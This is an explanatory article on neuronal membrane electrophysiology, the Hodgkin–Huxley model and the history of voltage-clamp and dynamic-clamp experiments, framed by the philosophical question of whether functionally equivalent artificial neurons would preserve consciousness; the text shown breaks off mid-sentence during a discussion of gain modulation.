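# Reproducing the Electrical Behaviour of Neurons in Hardware, and What Dynamic-Clamp Experiments Show About Consciousness

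## What copying a neuron's electrical behaviour means

Neurons carry signals through the nervous system as brief changes in the small voltage across their outer membranes. Physiologists have had equations that predict those changes well since 1952. Since the early 1990s they have also been able to add simulated parts to living cells with the dynamic clamp, in which a computer reads a cell's voltage and injects the current that a simulated channel would have passed. Engineers have also built electronic circuits that produce neuron-like voltages.

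Some philosophers have argued since 1980 that if an artificial part could take over a neuron's work without changing anything in the rest of the brain, a brain rebuilt from such parts one neuron at a time would be as conscious as the original. Whether anyone can make such a part is largely an electrical question that laboratories can test.

### The membrane as a circuit

A cell membrane is a thin sheet of fatty molecules between two salt solutions. Ions, the charged atoms dissolved in those solutions, cannot cross the fat. Charge therefore collects on either side, and the membrane acts as a capacitor, a device that stores charge on two surfaces separated by an insulator. Proteins that span the sheet form pores called ion channels, and most kinds of channel admit only one or a few types of ion. The membrane potential, V, is the voltage between the inside and the outside of the cell. In a resting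 neuron it is typically around −70 millivolts (mV), with the inside negative.

Voltage and concentration differences both push ions through an open channel. Each kind of channel has a reversal potential, E, the voltage at which the two pushes cancel and no net current flows. Hall's *Neuronal transmission*, a textbook chapter from the University of Sussex, puts it at +62 mV for sodium, which is much more concentrated outside the cell than inside. For potassium, which is more concentrated inside, it is somewhat below the resting potential. The current through a set of channels is g(V − E), where g is the conductance, in nanosiemens (nS), a measure of how easily current passes through the open channels.

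All these channels sit side by side in one membrane, so their currents add up, and the total determines how fast the voltage changes:

C dV/dt = −Σ g(V − E) + I

C is the capacitance of the membrane and dV/dt is the rate at which its voltage changes. Their product is the current that charges the capacitor. The sum covers every kind of channel, each with its own g and E. It has a minus sign because physiologists count current flowing out of the cell as positive, and outward current makes V more negative. I is the current an experimenter injects through an electrode. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, drew this circuit for the giant axon of the squid. An axon is the long fibre that carries a neuron's output. Their circuit had three branches besides the capacitor: one for sodium, one for potassium and a small "leak"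 for everything else.

If a cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads is resting at −70 mV and opens 10 nS of channels whose reversal potential is 0 mV, the current is 10 × (−70), or 700 picoamperes flowing inward. The voltage starts to climb at 7 mV per millisecond, but the climb slows because the current shrinks along with V − E. An injected current fixed at 700 picoamperes would not shrink, so adding a current to a cell is different from adding a channel.

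With no injected current, V settles where the channel currents cancel, at Σ gE / Σ g. This is the average of the reversal potentials, weighted by conductance, so a neuron changes its voltage by changing its conductances.

### One action potential

The main signal of most neurons is the action potential, or spike, a voltage pulse that travels down the axon. Hall gives typical figures for a mammalian cell. Some input first depolarises the membrane, making V less negative. At about −55 mV, voltage-gated sodium channels begin to open. Sodium flows in and depolarises the membrane further, which opens more sodium channels, and V rises rapidly to around +40 mV. V does not reach sodium's +62 mV, for two reasons. First, the sodium channels inactivate when a second gate on the inner side of each channel closes within a fraction of a millisecond. Second, potassium channels, which open more slowly, let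 potassium out and bring V back down. Many of them are also slow to close, so V dips below its resting level before it recovers. The whole event takes less than five milliseconds.

The cell cannot fire again until the inactivation gates reopen, however strong the input. This refractory period also keeps the spike moving one way. Charge entering one stretch of axon depolarises the next stretch and sets off a spike there, while the stretch behind is still unable to respond. Thin bare axons conduct spikes at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, and thick axons insulated with myelin conduct them at up to 100 metres per second.

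Hodgkin and Huxley found that sodium conductance in the squid axon rises continuously but steeply with depolarisation, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 mV. Spikes are still all-or-none because of feedback: sodium current depolarises the membrane, which raises the sodium conductance further. Below threshold, the outward currents exceed the inward sodium current and the membrane potential returns to rest, while above it the sodium current is larger and the depolarisation reinforces itself. A copy of the sodium conductance that reproduces this steepness will therefore produce a threshold without a separate mechanism for it.

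### From one neuron to the next

Most neurons pass signals on chemically, at junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches the end of the axon, the depolarisation opens calcium channels there. Calcium is more than ten thousand times as concentrated outside the cell as inside, so it rushes in. It binds to synaptotagmin, a protein on small membrane bags filled with a chemical transmitter. The bags then fuse with the cell membrane and release the transmitter into the gap between the two cells. According to Südhof (2012), in *Calcium Control of Neurotransmitter Release*, calcium triggers fusion in a few hundred microseconds, and possibly in under a hundred.

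The gap between the two cells is only about 20 nanometres wide. At a typical excitatory synapse, the concentration of the transmitter glutamate in the gap rises above one millimolar and then decays with a time constant of about 1.2 milliseconds, according to *Approaches and Limitations in the Investigation of Synaptic Transmission and Plasticity*. Meanwhile, glutamate binds to receptors on the receiving cell, many of which are ion channels that open in response. A spike does not always release transmitter. *Presynaptic endoplasmic reticulum regulates short-term plasticity in hippocampal synapses* reports a release probability of only 10 to 20 per cent per spike for synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

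The open receptors add one more term to the receiving cell's membrane equation. *Mean-field description and propagation of chaos in networks* gives the synaptic current as a conductance times the difference between V and a reversal potential, where the conductance is a maximum value multiplied by the fraction of channels open. Glutamate's channels drive V up towards threshold, but usually by too little for one synapse to fire the cell alone, so many inputs have to add together. The main inhibitory transmitter, GABA, opens channels that reverse at about −65 mV. Hall points out that in a cell sitting at −75 mV these channels depolarise the membrane slightly but still inhibit the cell, because they hold V near −65 mV, which is below threshold. A copy that reproduced only the direction of the voltage change would therefore wrongly treat this synapse as excitatory.

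Other receptors, which are not channels, start chemical reactions inside the receiving cell. These reactions can change the cell's channels and much else over a longer time.

### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

The membrane equation does not specify how g changes over time. Hodgkin and Huxley worked that out from voltage-clamp recordings, in which an amplifier holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and the experimenter measures the current needed to keep it there.

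Those recordings showed an asymmetry. After a sudden depolarisation the potassium conductance rose only after a delay, along an S-shaped curve; when the voltage went back, the conductance began to fall at once. Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced this by supposing that potassium can pass only where four identical particles, now usually called gates, are all in the open position. All four must move before any current flows, and one moving back is enough to stop it. If n is the probability that any one gate is open, the chance that all four are open is n⁴:

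g_K = ḡ_K n⁴, with dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here ḡ_K is the conductance with every gate open. Closed gates, a fraction 1 − n of the total, open at the rate α, and open gates close at the rate β. During a spike, both rates change only with the voltage. At any fixed voltage, n settles towards α/(α + β) with a time constant of 1/(α + β). The review *Low-dimensional models of single neurons* (Chialva, González Boscá and Rotstein, 2023) gives the equation in terms of this steady-state value and time constant, the more common form today.

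In one of the 1952 axons, α was 0.21 and β was 0.70 per millisecond at rest, so n was 0.23 and n⁴ was about 0.003, and the potassium conductance was close to zero. A depolarisation of 25 mV changed the rates to 0.90 and 0.43, so n rose towards 0.68 with a time constant of 0.75 milliseconds, and n⁴ rose to about 0.21. Because the conductance is proportional to n⁴, it grew about seventyfold when each gate became three times as likely to be open.

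The sodium conductance depends on two kinds of gate. It equals ḡ_Na m³h, where m rises quickly on depolarisation and h, which represents inactivation, falls more slowly. With V and the potassium gating variable n, the model has four variables, each with its own equation.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted all the rates to voltage-clamp data and then, without further adjustment, calculated how the axon would behave when its voltage was free to change. They calculated in steps of a fraction of a millisecond, which was so laborious that they stopped some calculations halfway down the spike. The calculated spikes had the right height, duration and refractory period. Their threshold was about 6 mV above rest, compared with about 8 mV in the real membrane, and the calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in the axon. Because Hodgkin and Huxley had not tuned the equations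 to produce spikes, these results are strong evidence that voltage-dependent conductances of this kind are enough to explain them.

Reproducing the voltage is much weaker evidence about what the conductances are. Hodgkin and Huxley called their equations an "empirical description" and thought that quite different equations would probably have worked as well. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of their 1952 papers refers to ion channels, whose existence later researchers established. The equations therefore gave the right voltage before anyone knew what produced it. But they gave a larger exchange of potassium ions across the membrane during a spike than was measured in cuttlefish axons, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

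The original equations describe only the isolated squid axon, and only over short times. Physiologists have since fitted equations of the same form to other cells, adding terms for calcium currents, further potassium currents and many others. Chialva and colleagues call the whole family "models of HH type".

### Four things that "reproducing a neuron" can mean

The most modest aim is to reproduce a single current from the sum, such as one potassium current, by imitating its conductance and reversal potential. The rest of the cell stays the same, and the copy succeeds if the cell behaves as it would with the real channels in place.

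A larger aim is to copy the whole cell's voltage response, so that any current flowing in produces the same voltage over time in the copy as in the original. Hodgkin and Huxley did this to a fair approximation for the squid axon. Most neurons are harder to copy because they branch, and the voltage differs between branches. Many models ignore this and treat the cell as a single point. Chialva and colleagues note that such models cannot show how an input to a distant branch differs from the same input to the cell body.

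Reproducing the cell's place in a circuit is a different task, because the copy has to receive input from real neurons and act on them at the right moments and with the right strength. Even a perfect voltage response is not enough for this. A voltage in a computer doesn't release glutamate, so the copy needs a substitute for the synapses. But a fairly crude copy might be enough if the neighbouring cells respond only to the timing of its spikes and not to the shape of the voltage between them.

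Finally, a copy could reproduce everything the cell does, including running the chemical reactions that receptors set off, pumping ions back to where they came from, and changing the strength of its synapses. Hodgkin and Huxley said that a fibre that obeyed only their equations would run down, because the equations contain no pump. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* distinguishes whether their model is accurate, meaning nearly free of error, from whether it is complete, meaning that it has all the necessary parts. The same distinction applies to any copy, which may reproduce voltage very accurately but leave out most of the cell.

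Success in one of these senses does not carry over to the others, and the four stay separate in everything that follows.

### Consciousness and functional equivalence

Consciousness here means subjective experience. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that an organism is conscious if and only if there is "something it is like to be that organism". This definition does not refer to intelligence, speech or any other behaviour. Nagel allowed that conscious states cause behaviour and can be described by their function, but denied that such a description fully captures what they are.

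Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it consists of physically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. Activity in certain nerve fibres may play that role in humans. If some state of a silicon-based creature played the same role, the creature would, on this view, be in pain.

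Substrate independence is the thesis that a mental state depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Functionalism implies it, but a philosopher can accept it without being a functionalist, by holding that experience is something over and above any functional role and that, as a law of nature, the same organisation always brings the same experience. Multiple realizability is the related claim that one kind of mental state can occur in many kinds of physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 pointed to the very different nervous systems of mammals, birds and octopuses, all of which seem able to feel pain. These animals all have neurons, and the androids in the same literature are imagined, so extending the claim from cells to silicon depends on a judgement about what is possible.

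Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every relevant input, including inputs that never occur. A machine that replayed the spikes a neuron fired yesterday would match yesterday's outputs, but it would not be equivalent to the neuron because it would have fired the same spikes whatever the input. A neuron's response also depends on its current state, so "input" has to cover the whole history of inputs up to that moment. Where transmitter release is random, the copy has to match the probabilities. Equivalence is also relative to a list of inputs and outputs. Two devices may be equivalent for current in and voltage out but differ completely once the list includes glutamate. One clear mismatch is enough to refute a claim of equivalence, but matches can't prove it because an experiment can apply only some of the possible inputs.

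## From the voltage clamp to the dynamic clamp, 1949–1993

A neuron's voltage sets its conductances, and the conductances in turn change the voltage. Because a recorded spike results from this whole loop, it is hard to infer any one conductance from the recording. Physiologists first addressed this problem by holding the voltage fixed. Later they found a way to add an artificial conductance while leaving the loop running.

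### Holding the voltage or setting the current

*The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* reports that George Marmont, a postdoctoral researcher in Kenneth Cole's laboratory in the United States, began developing the voltage clamp just after the Second World War. Cole and Marmont each described it in print in 1949. An amplifier compares the measured membrane potential of a squid axon with a value chosen by the experimenter, and passes enough current to remove the difference. While V stays constant, dV/dt is zero and no current goes into charging the membrane, so the membrane equation reduces to I = Σ g(V − E). The amplifier's current then equals the total current through the channels. If the experimenter can isolate the current through one kind of channel, dividing it by V − E gives the conductance.

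Hodgkin visited Cole's laboratory in the spring of 1948 and noticed that the current in the first recordings began only after a systematic delay, which did not fit Huxley's earlier simulations of the spike. Back in Cambridge, he and Huxley guessed that slow electronics caused the delay. Both knew a good deal about feedback from their wartime work, Hodgkin's on airborne radar and Huxley's on naval gunnery, as *From Bernstein's rheotome to Neher‐Sakmann's patch electrode* recounts. Their own voltage-clamp recordings supplied the sodium and potassium conductances in their 1952 equations.

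Bauer, Lambert and White point out that fixing the voltage makes the highly nonlinear processes behind the spike linear. When V is constant, the rates α and β are constant too, and the fraction of open gates follows a simple exponential curve. But a cell under voltage clamp cannot fire a spike, so the method shows how the channels behave at each voltage but not how they change the cell's voltage.

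In current clamp, by contrast, the experimenter sets the current, often as a rectangular pulse, and the voltage moves freely. The cell can fire, but the recording does not show which conductances were responsible. Robinson and Kawai (1993), in *Injection of digitally synthesized synaptic conductance transients to measure the integrative properties*, saw the gap between current clamp and voltage clamp as an obstacle to studying synapses. A synapse produces a brief conductance in the receiving neuron, which changes the neuron's voltage. Voltage clamp measures the conductance but suppresses the voltage change, so neither method measures both.

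Most experimenters had dealt with this by injecting a current and treating it as a synaptic input. That works only when V is so far from the reversal potential that the driving force, V − E, hardly changes. At an excitatory synapse that reverses at 0 mV, a depolarisation from −70 to −60 mV reduces the driving force by only a seventh. But no fixed current can imitate an inhibitory synapse that reverses at −75 mV, even roughly, because the same depolarisation triples the driving force, from 5 to 15 mV, and the current changes direction if the cell goes below −75 mV.

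### Coupled heart cells and an artificial electrical synapse

Heart researchers were the first to imitate a conductance with a circuit. Neighbouring heart cells pass current to each other through gap junctions, channels that join the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. Some neurons have the same kind of link, called an electrical synapse. The current from cell 1 into cell 2 is g(V₁ − V₂), so the other cell's voltage takes the place of the reversal potential. To imitate a junction between two cells that do not touch, the equipment has to subtract V₂ from V₁, multiply the difference by a constant, inject the result into cell 2 and inject its negative into cell 1. A simple analog circuit can do this continuously without a computer.

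Scott built such a circuit for a doctoral thesis at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1979, and Wilders (2006), in *Dynamic clamp*, dates the method from that work. The circuit, which Scott named the "Ersatz Nexus", linked two clusters of beating heart cells from chick embryos. It could also cancel a real junction when its currents were reversed, and Scott used this to uncouple two clusters that had grown together and estimate the resistance of the junction between them.

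About a decade later, Joyner's group independently developed a similar circuit, which Tan and Joyner published in 1990 as the "coupling clamp". They connected two isolated ventricular cells through a variable resistance, and also connected single cells to a resistor and capacitor that stood in for a second cell.

In a 1998 experiment that Wilders reviews, Verheijck and colleagues used such a variable artificial link to couple two pacemaker cells from a rabbit's heart. The cells sat under separate microscopes, so the link was their only electrical contact. Uncoupled, one cell beat every 310 milliseconds and the other every 390. A conductance of 0.2 nS, about that of one or a few gap-junction channels, was enough to bring them to a common interval, although their spikes kept different shapes. At 10 nS the spikes nearly coincided and had nearly the same shape, and the cells beat every 333 milliseconds.

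Sharp, Abbott and Marder published an artificial electrical synapse between two isolated neurons in 1992. Their circuit was functionally identical to Tan and Joyner's, according to Prinz and Cudmore (2011) in *Dynamic clamp*, but Sharp, Abbott and Marder learned of the heart work only after submitting their paper, and acknowledged it in a note added in proof. They also made a partly artificial chemical synapse. When one neuron's voltage rose during its oscillation, the equipment released a brief pulse of real transmitter from a pipette onto the other neuron. The receiving cell's own receptors then opened and passed the current, so only the release was artificial, not the conductance.

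### The dynamic-clamp loop

Imitating a gap junction of fixed strength takes only subtraction and multiplication. Most conductances that shape a spike vary with voltage and time, so imitating one requires solving equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's while the cell is active. By the early 1990s, digital processors were just fast enough to do this. Prinz, Abbott and Marder (2004) recall in *The dynamic clamp comes of age* that some of the first programs were written in machine language, the processor's own numerical code, and that some looked up values in stored tables to save time.

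For a potassium conductance of the Hodgkin–Huxley form, ḡn⁴, one cycle runs as follows:

1. Sample the membrane potential V.
2. Find the rates α and β for that voltage and update the gating variable: the new n is n + Δt[α(1 − n) − βn], where Δt is the length of the cycle.
3. Compute the conductance g = ḡn⁴ and the current g(V − E) that would flow out of the cell through it.
4. Inject a current of −g(V − E) and hold it until the next cycle.
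5. Return to step 1.

The sign changes in step 4 because membrane current counts as positive when it leaves the cell, while electrode current counts as positive when it enters. The electrode therefore has to inject a negative current to imitate positive ions leaving the cell.

Hodgkin and Huxley's general rate formulas of 1952 show how little changes in one cycle. They give a resting n of 0.32, somewhat higher than in the single axon described earlier. Suppose V has just jumped by 25 mV and a cycle lasts 0.05 milliseconds. α is now 0.19 and β is 0.09 per millisecond, so n rises by 0.05 × (0.19 × 0.68 − 0.09 × 0.32), or about 0.005. The conductance rises from about 1.05 to 1.12 per cent of its maximum. If V has changed again by the next cycle, the computer uses new rates.

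The method works because of the form of the membrane equation. With the injected current written in, the equation becomes

C dV/dt = −Σ g(V − E) − g_new(V − E_new)

The last term has the same form as the terms for the cell's own channels, so, apart from two approximations, the voltage will change just as it would if the membrane contained the extra channels. First, the injected current is always slightly out of date, because the computer calculated it from an earlier voltage. Second, all the current enters at the electrode, whereas real channels may be spread over the cell. Neither approximation matters much if V changes little during each cycle and the cell is small and compact.

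With a few changes, the loop can simulate other kinds of conductance. For a receptor that opens in response to a transmitter, the experimenter can specify in advance how g rises and falls, and the computer only multiplies g by V − E. For a synapse between two cells, the voltage of the first cell controls g in the second. A negative g cancels current through the cell's own channels.

### Why a prerecorded current is different

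Suppose an experimenter adds a constant conductance of 10 nS with a reversal potential of −75 mV. At a membrane potential of −50 mV, the driving force is 25 mV. The current through the imitated channels is therefore 0.25 nanoamperes (nA) outward, and the computer sets the injected current to −0.25 nA. At −60 mV, the driving force is 15 mV and the injected current is −0.15 nA. The injected current shrinks as it pulls the cell towards −75 mV, where it would be zero.

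Suppose the cell has a resting potential of −50 mV and an input resistance of 100 megaohms (a conductance of 10 nS), and ignore its voltage-dependent channels. The added conductance equals the cell's own, so V settles halfway between −50 and −75 mV, at −62.5 mV. At that voltage, the clamp injects −125 pA. A fixed current of −125 pA would bring the cell to the same voltage, so a recording of V alone would not show which was being used.

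A test pulse of 100 pA distinguishes the fixed current from the dynamic clamp. In the untreated cell, which has a resistance of 100 megaohms, the pulse changes the voltage by 10 mV. With the fixed current, the change is still 10 mV, because the current shifts the starting voltage but not the cell's resistance. With the dynamic clamp, the total conductance is 20 nS and the resistance is 50 megaohms, so the pulse changes the voltage by only 5 mV.

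| | Voltage before the pulse | Added current before the pulse | Added current late in the pulse | Voltage late in the pulse | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed current | −62.5 mV | −125 pA | −125 pA | −52.5 mV | 10 mV |
| Dynamic clamp | −62.5 mV | −125 pA | −175 pA | −57.5 mV | 5 mV |

The difference arises because the clamp changes its current by 50 pA as the cell depolarises, cancelling half of the test pulse. A fixed current cannot do this, because it is the same whether or not the pulse arrives. The conductance also makes the cell respond faster. The membrane's time constant is its capacitance divided by its total conductance, so in a 100-picofarad cell it falls from 10 milliseconds to 5, while a fixed current would leave it at 10.

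The same argument applies to a current that varies in a complicated way. An experimenter could record all the current the dynamic clamp injected during one trial and play it back into the same cell. If the cell started in the same state and received the same inputs, its voltage would follow the same course. But one extra input would change the voltage, and the recording would still supply the current calculated for the original voltage. The dynamic clamp would adjust the current to the new voltage, as the channels it simulates would.

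### Robinson and Kawai's synaptic conductances

The two digital systems of 1993 used this principle to different extents. Robinson and Kawai, working in Cambridge and Japan, imitated synapses with a conductance, g, that changed over time according to a stored template, whatever the cell did. Their computer used the cell's voltage only to calculate V − E. This is reasonable for the synapses they had in mind, because in earlier measurements they cited, the decay time of the fast glutamate current varied by only 10 per cent between −100 and 0 mV.

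They took the templates from nature. Under voltage clamp, they recorded spontaneous synaptic currents in small neurons that they had grown from the hippocampus of newborn rats. The fast excitatory currents decayed with a time constant of 1.5 to 4 milliseconds, and the inhibitory ones with a time constant of 30 to 40. Both fitted the formula

g(t) = K(1 − e^(−t/τ₁)) e^(−t/τ₂)

where K sets the size, τ₁ the speed of the rise and τ₂ the speed of the decay. Robinson and Kawai then blocked the natural synapses with drugs and injected conductances of this shape.

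A dedicated board with a 12-megahertz processor recalculated the current every 58.8 microseconds, or about 17,000 times a second. The arithmetic took less than 5 microseconds of each cycle, and timing and data handling used the rest. In *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig*, Desai, Gray and Johnston (2017) demonstrated a system that ran at about 100,000 cycles a second and that an experimenter could build for less than $100.

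Robinson and Kawai first tested the system on a model cell made of a resistor and a capacitor, for which they could calculate the correct voltage. The measured voltage was very close to the calculated one, which is good evidence that the electronics could impose a conductance on a passive circuit. A spiking cell is a harder test because its voltage changes faster, and Robinson and Kawai warned that cells with much larger active currents would need a shorter cycle and a faster amplifier.

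In living neurons, the artificial synapses behaved as conductances should. When Robinson and Kawai used a background current to move a cell between −100 and −25 mV, an inhibitory conductance with a reversal potential of −60 mV depolarised the cell at −100 mV and hyperpolarised it at −25 mV. When they increased an excitatory conductance in equal steps, each step added less voltage than the last because the cell was approaching that conductance's reversal potential. Near −35 mV, the neuron's own voltage-dependent channels dominated the response and produced a small spike.

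The injected current had a quite different shape from the conductance it represented. In one trial it peaked about half a millisecond before the conductance, fell in two phases and then rose again to a small late peak. An experimenter who assumed that a synaptic current has the same shape as the conductance would have injected the wrong current even on the first attempt.

Robinson and Kawai also gave one neuron two identical excitatory inputs in quick succession. The cell did not fire when the inputs were 10 milliseconds or more apart. At shorter separations it fired a spike, which was largest at 5 milliseconds and shrank as the inputs moved closer still, even though the peak of the combined conductance kept rising. Robinson and Kawai suggested that neurons might amplify inputs that arrive at a preferred frequency. Their evidence was limited to one cell, whose spikes varied considerably in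 size from trial to trial, but the experiment measured how a living cell responds to an exactly known pair of conductances, which the older methods could not do.

Robinson and Kawai noted that current from an electrode does not reproduce the chemical effects that calcium has inside the cell when it enters through real channels. They saw a use for this limitation, because a response that appears with the artificial conductance must have a purely electrical cause.

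### Three demonstrations in crab neurons

Sharp, O'Neil and colleagues (1993) went further by computing the conductance itself from the voltage, and they named the method the dynamic clamp. They worked on the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Its neurons are large and individually identifiable, which makes it convenient for testing changes to a circuit.

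Their first demonstration compared an artificial conductance with a real one. They applied 0.1 millimolar GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, to a cultured crab neuron for 30 seconds. They then used the dynamic clamp to inject a conductance with a reversal potential of −75 mV that rose with a time constant of 5 seconds and fell with one of 15 seconds. During both runs they injected a current pulse of −0.5 nA every three seconds to test the cell's resistance. Both real and simulated GABA made the membrane potential more negative and the responses to the pulses smaller.

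Sharp and colleagues chose the time course of the artificial conductance, so the similar timing of the two responses is not surprising. The combination of a more negative voltage and smaller responses to the pulses is better evidence that the conductance mimicked GABA. In a passive cell, a conductance large enough to halve the response to the pulses must also move V halfway to the reversal potential, which would take this neuron from −46 mV to about −60 mV. A fixed current could have made the voltage more negative, but the responses to the pulses would have stayed at full size. Prinz and colleagues, two of whom were among the original experimenters, write that the dynamic clamp changed the neuron's conductance "in exactly the same way" as GABA. The traces do show that the artificial conductance reproduced both of GABA's main electrical effects, but "exactly" is a strong word for a comparison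 between two voltage traces from a cultured neuron.

The second demonstration used a voltage-dependent conductance, which requires the full loop. Proctolin is a small peptide that changes the activity of neurons in the ganglion, partly by switching on a voltage-dependent current. Sharp and colleagues simulated that current in a neuron of the intact ganglion. They separately varied its maximal conductance, which scales the current at every voltage, and its activation curve, which gives the fraction of the conductance switched on at each voltage. Shifting the curve along the voltage axis changes the voltage at which the current starts to act, and this affected the neuron differently from changing the maximal conductance. The experiment required the artificial current because an experimenter using real proctolin can vary the dose but cannot shift the activation curve at will.

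In the third demonstration, Sharp and colleagues made two neurons with no natural connection inhibit each other. The computer sampled both voltages. It used the first neuron's voltage to set the conductance, g, of an artificial synapse onto the second, and the second neuron's voltage to calculate the current through that conductance. It did the same in the other direction. The current injected into neuron 1 was −g(V₂)(V₁ − E), and the current injected into neuron 2 was −g(V₁)(V₂ − E). In practice, g also took time to follow the voltage, as it does at a real synapse. Unlike the artificial chemical synapse of 1992, this one used no transmitter or receptors. The two cells formed a circuit only while the computer was running, and they concluded that experimenters could now "form new networks at will".

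The two 1993 groups seem not to have known of each other's work, and Robinson and Kawai did not cite the research on heart cells. Prinz and Cudmore attribute the poor communication between heart and nerve researchers partly to terminology, since laboratories used different names for the method, including "conductance injection", "coupling clamp" and "reactive current clamp". Robinson had published a preliminary report in 1991, and in 1994 the two groups exchanged letters in *Trends in Neurosciences* about who had been first.

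## Adding and removing ion currents in living cells, 1994–2026

In the GABA comparison of 1993, the experimenters supplied both the real conductance and the simulated one. In a harder test, the experimenter blocks one of the cell's own currents with a drug, notes what the cell can no longer do, and then adds a computed version of that current to see whether the ability returns.

Blocking a current with a drug can show that the current is necessary for a cell's behaviour, but some doubt remains because drugs often act on several kinds of channel. If a simulated current restores the behaviour while the drug is still present, physiologists call it a rescue. A rescue removes much of the doubt, since the drug's other effects were evidently not enough to prevent the behaviour. It also tests the simulation, because the equations must include the properties of the real current that the behaviour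 depends on.

### Two potassium currents in a sea slug neuron

R20 is an identifiable neuron in *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. When it fires repeatedly, its spikes grow wider. Calcium channels stay open longer during a wide spike, which usually increases transmitter release. Ma and Koester (1996), in *The role of K+ currents in frequency-dependent spike broadening*, used the dynamic clamp to find out which currents cause the widening. Prinz and colleagues describe their main results.

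Ma and Koester drove the cell with current pulses at 7 Hz and overlaid 65 of its spikes, about nine seconds of firing. Under normal conditions the spikes started narrow and then broadened. Ma and Koester then applied 50 millimolar tetraethylammonium and 10 millimolar 4-aminopyridine, two drugs that block potassium channels. The broadening disappeared because even the first spikes were now wide. It returned when they added two simulated potassium currents with the drugs still in the bath. One current was a delayed rectifier, which resembles the potassium current of the squid axon, and the other was an A-type current, which switches on quickly and then inactivates.

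A likely cause of the broadening is that some potassium channels inactivate during one spike and have not recovered 143 milliseconds later, when the next one begins. Less potassium current is then available to bring the voltage down, so the spike lasts longer. To reproduce this in the drugged cell, the computer's gating variables had to build up the same deficit from spike to spike, as well as shape each spike correctly.

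Ma and Koester also did the reverse, subtracting the same two conductances in a different cell without the drugs. This only partly reproduced the drugs' effect. The drugs may have blocked other channels too, and they reached the whole cell, whereas the electrode could cancel current only at one point.

Errors in the equations also have a larger effect when a current is subtracted than when it is added. Suppose that at some moment during a spike the real potassium channels contribute 100 nS and everything else contributes 5 nS. If the simulated conductance is 10 per cent too small, adding it to a blocked cell gives a total of 95 nS instead of 105. Subtracting it from an unblocked cell leaves 15 nS instead of 5, three times the correct value. If the simulated conductance is 10 per cent too large, subtraction leaves −5 nS. A cell with a negative total conductance is unstable, because any small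 departure from its equilibrium voltage grows.

A simulated current can also give a cell a new behaviour. In *Cellular short-term memory from a slow potassium conductance*, Turrigiano, Marder and Abbott (1996) added a simulated potassium conductance, Kv1.3, which inactivates and recovers slowly, to cultured neurons from the stomatogastric ganglion. When depolarised, the neurons now fired only after a long delay. They then stayed more excitable for many seconds because much of the added conductance was still inactivated. In bursting neurons, a depolarisation could cause a long-lasting switch between bursting and steady firing. The cell's own ion channels and the simulated conductance together produced this short-term memory, which was stored as a slowly changing variable in the computer.

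### Cancelling the electrode's leak in leech neurons

The heartbeat of the medicinal leech depends on pairs of neurons that inhibit each other and fire in alternating bursts. When physiologists blocked the inhibition with the drug bicuculline and recorded from a cell through a sharp electrode, the cell fired steadily instead of in bursts, so they concluded that it could not burst without its partner. In 2002, experimenters recorded from outside the cells and found that isolated neurons did burst on their own, regularly in seven of ten preparations (reviewed by Prinz and colleagues).

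The experimenters suspected that the electrode itself was affecting the neuron's firing. Ions of all kinds can leak through the membrane where the electrode pierces it, which adds a conductance with a reversal potential near 0 mV. The experimenters used the dynamic clamp to add a conductance of −1 to −6 nS with the same reversal potential, so that the injected current cancelled the leak. Bursts appeared in five of six experiments, but each neuron produced only one to three bursts of two to nine spikes, and then fired sporadically or fell silent.

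Prinz and colleagues interpret the result as the neuron's natural activity. The recordings from outside the cell support this better than the brief rescue does. Piercing a cell may also change its internal calcium or acidity, which a negative conductance would not correct, and bicuculline may encourage bursting by blocking a potassium current. But the rescue is good evidence that the leak was at least part of the problem.

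The experimenters also injected a constant current that moved the voltage by a similar amount, and it produced no bursts. This suggests that the cell needed its conductance reduced, not just its voltage lowered. The control was not decisive. In the experimenters' computer model, a constant current could restore bursting if the leak was small, but only within a range about 0.02 nA wide, which they could have missed in the experiment.

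That model, which had nine voltage-dependent currents, helps to explain why the rescue was so fragile. With the leak's reversal potential at −63.5 mV, the model neuron burst only if its leak conductance was between 9.3 and 10.5 nS. An electrode leak of as little as 0.3 nS could stop the bursting. But a pair of model neurons that inhibited each other burst over a much wider range of leak conductances, and real pairs kept bursting with an electrode in one of the cells. How accurate a copy has to be therefore depends partly on the cells around it, since an error of 1 nS can change what an isolated neuron does but have little effect on the same neuron in its circuit.

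### Simulated synaptic bombardment and gain

Neurons in a slice of brain tissue receive few of the thousands of synaptic inputs a second that they would receive in a living brain. Chance, Abbott and Reyes (2002), in *Gain Modulation from Background Synaptic Input*, used the dynamic clamp to supply this missing background to neurons in slices of rat cortex. Their computer generated random excitatory inputs at 7,000 a second and inhibitory inputs at 3,000 a second, each of which briefly raised a conductance. The combined conductance had a reversal potential of −57 mV, so excitation and inhibition roughly cancelled at typical membrane potentials. The background still made the cell much more conductive and made its voltage fluctuate by a few millivolts.

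Chance and colleagues then injected a constant driving current and counted spikes. A neuron's gain is the slope of its firing rate plotted against this current. In one cell, the gain was 34.4 Hz per nanoampere with no background, 25.2 with the standard background, 17.5 when they doubled the input rates and 12.7 when they tripled them. Gain fell consistently in 15 of 18 neurons, although the experimenters used the same settings for every cell. In another neuron, rescaling the driving current made the four curves coincide, so the background had divided the effect of the drive rather than subtracting a fixed amount from it. In some cells the curve also moved sideways.

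Raising the input rates increases both the average conductance and the random fluctuations, and the dynamic clamp allowed the experimenters to change one without the other. In eight neurons, they added a steady conductance of 32 nS, equal to the average of the doubled background but without its noise. The curve moved sideways and its slope stayed the same. A simple model neuron explains this. When it fires fast enough, its rate is roughly proportional to

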